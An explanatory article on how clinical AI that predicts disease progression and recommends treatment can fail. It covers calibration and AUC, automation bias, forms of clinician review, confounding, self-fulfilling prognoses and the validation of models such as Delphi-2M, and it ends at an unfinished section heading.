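# Clinical AI that predicts disease progression and recommends treatment: how it fails and what human review can catch

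## What these systems do and where a clinician reviews them

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict how a patient's illness will develop and to suggest what to do about it. The software uses the patient's electronic health record, which includes test results, vital signs, diagnoses, drugs and notes. Some products estimate a risk, while others suggest a dose or write a plan. Most are clinical decision support, meaning they advise a clinician about a particular patient and the clinician makes the decision. How well this protects patients depends on what the clinician can check and how much time they have to check it.

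### Three kinds of system

A prognostic model estimates a patient's chance of a future outcome, such as death, relapse or kidney failure. Developers take past patients' records, note who later had the outcome, and fit a formula that turns the earlier measurements into a probability. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common target because early treatment matters and the early signs resemble those of many other conditions.

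In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis model made by Bayesian Health. This type of clearance means the agency found the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to FDA (2026), the software uses 115 items from the patient's record and updates its prediction within an hour of new data. When the risk of sepsis within 24 hours is high, it displays a flag in the record with a summary of the clinical factors that may have contributed. The flag does not recommend a treatment, and staff are not to use it as their sole basis for judging that a patient has sepsis or will develop it. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that the system was first used in 2023, at several health systems including the Cleveland Clinic.

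A treatment-recommending model outputs an action, such as a drug, a dose or a care plan. EndoTool IV Cloud, which FDA cleared on 1 May 2026, recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The clinician sets a target range for blood glucose, and the software calculates the next dose from current and earlier readings. FDA leaves the final dose to the healthcare professional, who has to consider the patient's overall condition. For example, insulin lowers potassium, so a dose that suits the glucose reading can endanger a patient whose potassium is already low. Staff have to check for low potassium before treatment starts.

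Researchers train some dosing models by reinforcement learning. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Nephrology*, compares the method to a game in which a player acts, receives a reward and learns the new state of play. For a patient in intensive care, the state is the latest set of measurements and the action is a dose. Developers choose the reward, for example +1 if the patient survives and −1 if not. Training searches for the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) with the highest expected total reward over the stay, so a dose that helps the patient for an hour but causes harm the next day should score badly. Developers may not test random doses on patients, so they usually train the program on records of the doses that doctors gave, and it has to estimate what other doses would have done.

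Much of this work has not yet reached routine care. Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management* described an insulin model, for patients recovering from heart surgery, that could "eventually" become part of hospital record systems. Researchers had similar plans for a septic-shock model, according to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*.

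A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers in text. A general-purpose model can write a whole care plan from a case summary, including tests to order, drugs, doses and a date for the next visit. UpDoc, which FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025, does far less. HLTH (2026) describes it as patient-facing software that works within tight limits under a clinician's supervision, and cites a trial of insulin adjustment as supporting evidence. UpDoc's makers won clearance by comparing it with EndoTool, a drug-dose calculator. FDA put both products in a regulatory class named after lung-function calculators.

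A full care plan is harder to review than a dose. A doctor can check a dose against the usual range, but to judge a plan she must also notice what is missing. If the AI leaves blood cultures out of a plan for a septic patient, it has omitted a test the patient needs (a model omission), and nothing in the text points to the gap.

### Two ways for a risk score to be right

A prognostic model can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is calculated from every possible pair of one patient who has the outcome and one who does not. It is the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration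 is how well predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome.

Suppose four of the ten patients on a ward develop sepsis. Model A gives five patients a risk of 20%, and one of them develops sepsis. It gives the other five a risk of 60%, and three of them do. The predicted risks match the observed rates. Pairing each patient who develops sepsis with each who doesn't makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The septic patient has the higher risk in 12 pairs, the same risk in 10 and the lower risk in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Model B halves each of A's risks, and model C gives all ten patients a risk of 40%.

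| Model | Risk for the five patients of whom one develops sepsis | Risk for the five patients of whom three do | AUC | Cases predicted (four occur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 0.71 | 4 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 0.71 | 2 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 0.50 | 4 |

If the ward calls a doctor for anyone at 50% or above, model A brings the doctor to five patients, three of whom will become septic. Model B brings the doctor to nobody, although its AUC is the same. Model C has the right average and is useless for deciding whom to see first. (Ten patients are enough for the arithmetic, but a hospital needs far more to measure calibration.)

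A model that performs like A where its developers built it can perform like B in a hospital with sicker patients. This is one form of dataset shift, a difference in patients or practices between the data a model learned from and the setting where it is used. Good results on both measures don't show whether acting on the score helps anyone, partly because a prediction can change treatment in a way that helps bring about the predicted outcome.

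### From the record to the order

A hypothetical patient illustrates where errors occur. He is 71, weighs 80 kilograms and arrives at an emergency department feverish and confused. The hospital runs a sepsis model, then a dosing model.

The process starts when a nurse enters the patient's vital signs and weight in the record and the laboratory returns the first results. The scale reads 176 pounds, and the nurse types 176 into a field meant for kilograms. Other errors are less obvious, such as a drug he stopped last year that is still on his list, or a blood test that hasn't been drawn yet. The nurse can catch a wrong entry immediately, and so can the pharmacist or doctor who goes over the record with his family. The weight error is harder to catch after that, because every later calculation uses the 176.

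The sepsis model then computes a risk of 62%, which is above the 50% threshold the hospital has set, so a flag appears. The figure could be wrong because of a bad input or poor calibration, or because the patient belongs to a group on which nobody has validated the model. For the Bayesian Health device, FDA's list of such groups includes children, maternity patients, people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes and trauma patients whom staff have not yet stabilised. A doctor can catch a false alarm by examining the man at the bedside. If he had sepsis but the model had computed a risk of 40%, no flag would have appeared, and only someone who was already worried about him could have caught the mistake.

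The patient's blood pressure stays low after intravenous fluids, and the doctor diagnoses septic shock. The usual first drug is norepinephrine, which tightens the blood vessels. The dosing model recommends 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The patient weighs 80 kilograms, so he should get 8 micrograms a minute, but the weight field contains 176, his weight in pounds, and the screen shows 17.6. Anyone who has seen the patient and checks the calculation can find this error.

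Some hours later the model recommends adding a second drug, vasopressin, and the doctor can't check that recommendation with arithmetic. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching series for emergency physicians, cites guidelines that add vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 to 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and describes the triggers as vague. If the recommendation comes at 0.15, the doctor may think it is early, but she has no firm standard for calling it wrong.

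She now has to accept the suggestion, change it or reject it. She may know things that are missing from the record, such as that his hands have turned cold or that a bag of fluid has only just run through. She may also be covering twenty other patients at three in the morning. She can make the error herself, by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice.

The last step is the order. The doctor enters it, a pharmacist verifies it and a nurse programs the pump. The nurse is the last person who can stop a wrong dose before it reaches the patient. Even when the decision is sound, someone can misplace a decimal point or pick the wrong line in a menu. Ordering software often adds its own alerts. In the simulated system used in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), an alert appeared as soon as the user entered a doubtful prescription. The user could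 open a drug reference from the alert, and could either remove the drug or give a reason and prescribe it anyway.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. The idea comes from aviation, where computers had begun to plan fuel-efficient routes and detect faults. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline-type cockpits and described people who relied on an automated cue instead of looking for themselves. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, distinguished two resulting errors, a distinction medicine has adopted. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong AI advice and an omission error by failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) extended the research to clinical decision support with a systematic review, *Automation bias*.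 In 2017, Lyell and colleagues wrote that most of the research still came from outside health care, chiefly from aviation and process control.

The doctor who orders 17.6 micrograms because the screen shows 17.6 makes a commission error, as does one who withholds a safe drug because of a false alert. A nurse who overlooks a feverish, confused man because no flag has appeared makes an omission error. This is the clinician's error and is different from a model omission, but the two can occur together. For example, the model's plan may leave out blood cultures, and the doctor, with nothing to remind her, may not order any.

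Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors. People may act on the advice before they look at anything else, in which case more time and a reminder to check other evidence could help. Or they may look at the contrary evidence and discount it, in which case showing more data on the screen is unlikely to change much.

Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which a clinician rejects AI advice that was right. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Hildt, 2025) discusses software in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. The dispatcher is free to ignore the alert but, because it comes without a reason, cannot tell a correct alert from a false one. Telling staff to be more sceptical does not solve this, because a reviewer who rejected every suggestion would never follow wrong advice but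 would also add nothing to the patient's care.

### Four forms of human review

Human review is any arrangement in which a person can approve, change, stop or later audit what the AI proposes. A useful way to tell them apart is by what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

Under approval before action, nothing happens until a clinician agrees. EndoTool works this way, as did a pilot of CURATE.AI, dosing software for high blood pressure and diabetes. *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* reports that the physician received a suggested dose at each clinic visit and chose the dose to prescribe, and the team recorded whether the two doses matched. Approval takes time on every case, including the many in which the suggestion is fine. The reviewer needs to see the inputs and the patient's present condition as well as the suggested dose,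 or she has only the software's output to go on. She also needs the authority to order something else. Most busy people will follow the suggestion if departing from it takes a supervisor's signature and following it does not.

When a reviewer has the power to override, the system's proposal takes effect unless she steps in. For example, the user of an insulin pump that adjusts its own rate can stop it but does not confirm each change. This takes little time per decision, but the reviewer has to stay attentive throughout to notice a problem before it causes harm, and she needs some sign of trouble that does not come from the software itself. She also has to be able to act immediately. A nurse who must find a doctor before pausing an infusion has a much weaker power to override than one who can pause it herself.

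Escalation sends only selected cases to a person, and the rest proceed without review or go unnoticed. Of the two sepsis products in the FDA documents, the older one scores a patient once, after a clinician has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. The Bayesian Health device monitors every adult in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, so it helps decide which patients the staff look at. Automatic prescription renewal can also use escalation, with routine requests going through and doubtful ones passing to a clinician. Escalation can save a great deal of time, but it relies on the selection rule, and a dangerous case that the rule classes as routine reaches nobody. The reviewer often has no prior knowledge of the patient's case, so she needs the reason for the referral, enough of the history to judge it, and the authority to take over the case completely.

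Later audit covers many patients at once, so it can uncover problems that no bedside reviewer could see. It comes too late to help the man who received 17.6 micrograms a minute, but it may lead someone to fix the weight field. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge calibration across a population. He endorses Sokol's advice, from a September 2026 opinion article, that clinicians should record their reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Such notes make disagreements with the software visible. Sánchez also proposes override rates, meaning how often clinicians reject the software's advice, as a possible safety indicator that still needs testing. A low rate can mean that the advice is good or that reviewers have stopped reading it, so auditors also need the suggestion, the decision, the treatment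 given and the outcome for each patient. They need working hours set aside for the job and the authority to have a threshold changed or the software switched off.

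## Theory: why an accurate prediction can lead to a worse treatment

An auditor checks a prognostic model by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. A close match shows that the model predicts well for people who get the same care as those patients did. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how this patient would do on each option. A model can predict outcomes under the usual care very accurately and still lead doctors to choose the worse option, and its measured accuracy can even go up as patients do worse.

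### Risk under usual care and risk under each treatment

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes risk "under current care" from predictions under interventions, such as a patient's risk if she starts a drug and her risk if she does not. Predictions under interventions are also called counterfactual predictions, because the patient either starts the drug or doesn't, so at least one of the outcomes never happens.

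The two kinds of risk are related by simple arithmetic. Take a group of patients who look alike to the model, and suppose doctors treat some of them more or less at random. Then:

risk under usual care = (share treated × risk if treated) + (share untreated × risk if untreated)

Suppose a group of pneumonia patients has a condition that worries doctors, who send 90% of them to intensive care and the rest home. In intensive care 5% die, and at home 25% die. The group's risk under usual care is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%, or 7%, so a model that predicts 7% for this group is perfectly calibrated. But the risk is 7% only because doctors send most of these patients to intensive care. If the hospital takes 7% to be a low risk and sends everyone in the group home, 25% will die.

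### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case of this kind. In the mid-1990s a US project tested whether machine learning could predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. On one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Another method, less accurate but easy to read, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

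The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatics, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns nobody could see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but a person could see its weight for asthma and change it.

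Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, and asthma again appeared to be protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it to show a higher risk, but the size of the increase is hard to estimate because the records include few asthmatics who stayed at home. A human reviewer can also catch this error easily if she sees the rule. Any doctor would object to a rule that asthma lowers risk, but might accept a low risk estimate for an asthmatic patient if the rule behind it weren't shown.

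The distortion arises because doctors treat patients who look sicker more aggressively, so the records mix the effects of the treatment with the effects of whatever prompted it. This is called confounding by indication. In the pneumonia records it made a dangerous condition look safe, and elsewhere it can make a useful drug look harmful. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk built on more than 400,000 patients. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes her entry to show no such drugs, the predicted risk drops to 8%. Stopping the drugs would not make her safer. The people taking them most likely had a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk and was missing from the model.

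Developers have tried several ways around the problem:

- Some use only treated or only untreated patients, but doctors selected those patients too. A systematic review of models for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs, found 58 studies, all of them limited to patients who had received it. Eleven of the 58 gave the decision to start ECMO as their main purpose.
- Others ignore treatment. The developers of QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding on statins, ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period. Someone may therefore score as low risk because similar people later took a statin.
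- Adding more variables can make things worse. In a model of covid-19 deaths built on more than 17 million British records, smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, so it had already counted part of the harm under another heading. Policymakers at first took smoking to be protective, and France almost left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

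Van Geloven and colleagues argue that more computing power cannot solve this problem. A more flexible model fits the records more closely, including the distortion in them.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Once a hospital starts using a model, its predictions change treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two examples. A high predicted risk of readmission may prompt extra help after discharge, which keeps the patient well and makes the prediction look wrong. Doctors may also withdraw life support because the model predicted a high risk of death. The prediction is then self-fulfilling, because it looks right after leading to the patient's death.

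Doctors can produce such predictions without AI. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients at a Pittsburgh centre who were unresponsive after their hearts had stopped and restarted. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Small groups drawn from 38 international experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if full treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. The experts often disagreed, and nobody can now test their estimates. The median estimate was below 1%, so the study does not suggest that most of these patients would have lived.

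*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines how self-fulfilling prognoses affect medical knowledge. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, the patient dies whether or not the prognosis was correct, so the doctors can't learn from a mistaken one. A clinician reviewing an AI prediction has the same difficulty, because the patient's death looks like evidence that the software was right.

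### A worked example with radiotherapy

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that standard accuracy checks can miss this kind of harm. It starts with an imaginary cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them with radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

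Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive. Without it, 20% of the fast group survive. Before the centre adopts the model, all 200 patients get radiotherapy, and 70 + 50 = 120 survive. Afterwards, only the slow group gets it, and 70 + 20 = 90 survive, so 30 more patients die.

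For the AUC, a pair of one survivor and one patient who died is ranked correctly if the survivor's tumour was slow-growing and the other patient's was fast-growing. Pairs with the same type of tumour are ties and again count as half.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 survive, 30 die | 70 survive, 30 die |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50 survive, 50 die | 20 survive, 80 die |
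| All pairs | 120 × 80 = 9,600 | 90 × 110 = 9,900 |
| Correctly ranked pairs | 70 × 50 = 3,500 | 70 × 80 = 5,600 |
| Tied pairs | 70 × 30 + 50 × 50 = 4,600 | 70 × 30 + 20 × 80 = 3,700 |
| AUC | (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600 = 0.60 | (5,600 + 1,850) / 9,900 = 0.75 |

When a model gives only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in an appendix to their 2023 preprint. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing tumours. Before the model is used, these are 70/120 and 50/80, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards they are 70/90 and 80/110, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

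An auditor who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model had improved. A doctor reviewing one case at a time would also miss the problem, because most of the patients she left untreated would die, as she expected. In the paper's example, radiotherapy does not improve survival for patients with slow-growing tumours. If this is also true here, the centre could have treated only the patients with fast-growing tumours and still had all 120 survivors, with half as many people suffering side effects.

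### When a rising AUC means harm

Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose predicted probability of the outcome is above some threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They call the model harmful for a group of patients if that group does worse under this policy than under the previous one. A self-fulfilling model can still do good, for instance when patients who already had a good prognosis gain a treatment that helps them.

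The theorem covers a deliberately simple situation, with a single treatment, an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and one feature that divides patients into two groups. It has three conditions:

- Before deployment, the hospital treated everyone or no one.
- After deployment, it treats one group and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these conditions, some models are both self-fulfilling and harmful. The paper shows that a model is self-fulfilling, meaning its AUC does not fall after deployment, if the outcome is uncertain in both groups and treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either. In the radiotherapy example, the predicted outcome is survival, which radiotherapy never makes less likely, so the AUC would have held steady or risen whatever the exact numbers. Harm occurs when the hospital takes away a treatment that was helping a group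 or introduces one that hurts it. Neither condition depends on accuracy on past records, so a model can pass validation at several other hospitals and still do harm when doctors act on it.

Because only one group's treatment changes, the change in AUC gives some information about how that group's outcomes changed. The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls when they move closer together. Whether a rise or fall reflects better or worse outcomes depends on which group's treatment changed.

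| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | Whose treatment changes | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Those with a poor prognosis lose it | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Those with a good prognosis gain it | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Low-risk patients lose it | Benefit | Harm |
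| High-risk patients | No one | High-risk patients gain it | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the top row, and reversing it gives an example for the bottom row. Suppose the centre had at first treated no one, and 70% of the slow group and 20% of the fast group had survived. If it then used the model to give radiotherapy to the patients most likely to die, the number of survivors would rise from 90 to 120, but the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. A manager who judged the model by its AUC would switch it off, even though using it had saved 30 lives.

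Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of treatments, kept those that helped patients on average, and still found harmful self-fulfilling models, some with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. These models did not depend on extreme treatment effects or on large differences in effect between the groups. The simplicity of the setting is a serious limitation, since few hospitals treat everyone or no one and most models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work, and they recommend the table only for looking back at a model that a hospital deployed without proper evaluation. The theorem proves that good accuracy can accompany harm, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens.

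### Calibration before and after deployment

A calibration check would have detected the change at the cancer centre, where the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. It would also have flagged the reversed example, where the model predicted 20% and 50% survived. Poor calibration after deployment can come from harm, from benefit, or from something unrelated, such as a change in the patients.

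Good calibration is less reassuring than it sounds. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on the old records and stays so after deployment, then in each group either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. The argument is short. If the model is calibrated on the old records, its prediction for each group equals the group's old survival rate. If it is calibrated after deployment, the same prediction equals the new rate, so the two rates must be equal. The difference between them is:

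new rate − old rate = (share treated now − share treated before) × (survival if treated − survival if untreated)

For the fast group this is (0 − 1) × (50% − 20%), a drop of 30 percentage points. The difference is zero only if one of the two brackets is zero.

The paper concludes that a model that stays calibrated is no use for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because the theorem concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow group, and radiotherapy did nothing for their survival, the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated and 100 people would have avoided the side effects. The proof also assumes only two groups. In a larger model, patients with the same score can differ in other ways, and gains for some could cancel out losses for others.

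A hospital that notices poor calibration may retrain the model on its latest patients. At the cancer centre, the retrained model would predict 70% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. It would be well calibrated again, with an AUC of 0.75, and the case for withholding radiotherapy from the fast group would look stronger. Since nobody in that group receives radiotherapy any more, the new records would contain no evidence that it had helped. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical in which a model rules out ECMO for stem-cell transplant patients. ECMO technology then improves, but the hospital doesn't find out that these patients could now benefit.

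*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this naive updating can make a model perform worse. One proposed remedy, in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That leaves less data to learn from. To identify those outcomes, the hospital also needs a record of what the model predicted and what the doctor did in response.

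### Predicting cost instead of need

Developers can also choose the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, which depends on how the programme affects each patient. They assumed that those with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the developers used the next year's medical costs as a proxy for need.

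The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest that barriers to getting care, and the way the health system deals with Black patients, explain the difference. Because of this cost gap, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. When the researchers simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of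 those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team trained new models on the same data to predict different targets, and the choice of target made a large difference to which patients scored highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The second model predicted cost less accurately. Its highest-scoring group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

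Case-by-case review by doctors did little to correct the algorithm's bias. For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, doctors received background from the patient's records and a prompt to consider the programme. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so these figures do not reflect the doctors' judgement alone.

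### Estimating treatment effects and testing the policy

The simplest remedy is to keep prognostic models away from treatment decisions. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest using them for care planning and psychological support. If a hospital does want help in choosing treatments, its developers can build a model that estimates the outcome under each option, or the difference between options for patients with given characteristics. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, list four assumptions that allow researchers to estimate such differences from records:

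- Consistency: the treatment is well defined. If "radiotherapy" covers several very different doses, its estimated effect is a blend that may apply to no one.
- Exchangeability: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared on either option. This fails if doctors act on something they saw but never recorded, such as a septic patient's cold hands.
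- Positivity: every type of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. It fails for asthmatics if doctors send all of them to intensive care, and it fails at the cancer centre once nobody with a fast-growing tumour gets radiotherapy.
- No interference: one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This is doubtful when two patients need the last intensive care bed.

Researchers can check the data for violations of positivity, but they can't prove exchangeability from the records. To justify assuming it, they need enough medical knowledge to identify what drove the doctors' choices, and data on all of those factors and on when each patient started and stopped treatment.

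Such a model is also harder to check than an ordinary prognostic model, because there is no record of how a treated patient would have done without treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) first estimates how long patients would have survived under a stated treatment strategy, then measures the model's calibration and discrimination against those estimates. If the assumptions behind the estimates are wrong, the check can be wrong too. The same is true of off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a new treatment rule.

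Randomised trials ensure exchangeability because chance decides who gets the treatment, but predicting who benefits is still difficult. Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on two large trials of early aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They trained each method on two-thirds of the patients in a trial and tested it on the rest. With a typical model, the training patients predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse on it, and those predicted to benefit did better. This pattern disappeared in the test patients. Training on one trial and testing on the other gave the same result, and none of the 17 methods worked reliably on patients outside its training data. Aspirin may have much the same effect on most stroke patients, in which case there was little variation for the models to detect. Still, the study shows that individual treatment estimates can be unreliable even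 when they come from randomised data.

A hospital can avoid much of this by testing the policy itself. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which hospitals or clinicians get the model, then compare their patients' average outcomes. Van Geloven and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues both regard this as the best test. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weaker, because other changes in care over the same period can produce the difference.

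The trial doesn't require anyone's predicted risk to be correct, but it does need enough clusters for random assignment to balance the arms, and clinicians without the model must not pick up its advice from colleagues who have it. The result applies to the version of the model tested, used as those clinicians used it, on similar patients. Outcomes can be good on average even if one group did worse, so the researchers need to decide in advance which groups to examine. At the cancer centre, a trial that compared survival would have revealed the harm, with 120 survivors in every 200 patients under the old policy and 90 under the new one.

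## Tests on past records: progression forecasts and dosing rules

A trial takes years and needs hospitals willing to use an unproven model, so developers usually start with existing records. They give the model the early part of each patient's record and compare its output with what happened later. This tests a prognostic model directly, because the record contains the outcome the model tries to predict. The test is much weaker for a dosing rule, which may recommend a dose the patient never received, because the record doesn't show what would have happened at that dose.

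### Checking a forecast against what happened

The easiest check is to train a model on most of the patients and test it on the rest. This exposes patterns that arose by chance in the training data, but the test patients had the same doctors and laboratories as the training patients. In external validation, researchers run the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another hospital, country or period. If it does worse there, dataset shift is a likely reason. A 2025 review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, reports that a widely used sepsis alert from the records company Epic caught only 33% of cases in an independent check.

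Patients who drop out of the records make any such check less certain. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of dying within a year. The records show 15 deaths, and 25 patients moved away during the year. If the researchers count those 25 as survivors, the death rate is 15% and the model looks too pessimistic. If they leave them out, the rate is 15/75, or 20%, and the model looks accurate. The true rate could be anything from 15% to 40%. Statistical methods can use the time each patient was under observation, but most of them assume that the people who left had the same prospects as similar people who stayed. That assumption is doubtful if some left to be cared for by relatives.

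Treatment that starts after the prediction can also make a forecast hard to judge. Suppose a model predicts that 20% of a group of patients at a new hospital will develop kidney failure, but only 12% do. The model may be badly calibrated for these patients, or the hospital may have put more of them on a protective drug. Excluding everyone who started the drug doesn't settle the question, because doctors chose who got it and the remaining patients may differ in risk. External validation therefore tests a forecast under the care that the new hospital gives.

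### Delphi-2M in Britain and Denmark

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a forecasting model that adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to medical histories. The model takes a list of diagnoses with the patient's age at each one, plus sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. It then predicts a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. If the rate for a disease is λ, the chance of a diagnosis within a year is 1 − e^(−365.25λ), so a rate of 0.0003 a day means a chance of about 10%. The formula assumes the rate stays constant, which is reasonable only over short periods.

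The researchers trained the model on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers, and held back another 100,639 to test it. For the next diagnosis, the average AUC in the held-back group was 0.76. This AUC is calculated by comparing people of the same sex and similar age, so predicting more illness in older people does not raise it. Many of these diagnoses came soon after a related one, however. When the researchers gave the model only information from at least ten years earlier, the AUC fell to 0.70.

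They then ran a stricter test in two countries. They cut off each record at a fixed date, skipped a year, and compared the model's predictions with the diagnoses made in the year after that. The average AUC was 0.69 in UK Biobank and 0.67 among 1.93 million Danes, with no retraining. The small drop is impressive because the Danish data lacked smoking, drinking and body mass index. Still, an AUC of 0.67 means that when the model compares a person who got a diagnosis with one who didn't, it gives the wrong person the higher risk about a third of the time.

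Accuracy also varied widely between diseases. Delphi-2M did about as well as established risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than HbA1c, a single blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. The model can also generate whole future health histories, but these were only modestly more accurate than predictions based on age and sex alone. Starting from people's records at age 60, it got 17% of diagnoses right in the first year and less than 14% twenty years later, compared with 12–13% for the predictions from age and sex.

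The check on subgroups revealed several distortions:

- UK Biobank volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population. The model predicts different disease rates by ancestry and deprivation, in line with the diagnoses in its data.
- Most people joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join. Earlier deaths are therefore missing, which also distorts the rates of deadly diseases such as cancer. The researchers consider the model unreliable above the age of 80.
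- Some participants' hospital records were missing. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rate was on average ten times higher in people who had other hospital records. Some of that gap is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but some of it only reflects which files UK Biobank had obtained.

The last problem would be hard for a doctor to notice, because a low predicted risk of blood poisoning could mean either that the patient is healthy or that her hospital file never arrived. Shmatko and colleagues also warn against reading the model's associations as causes that a doctor could act on.

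### From forecasts to a choice of drug

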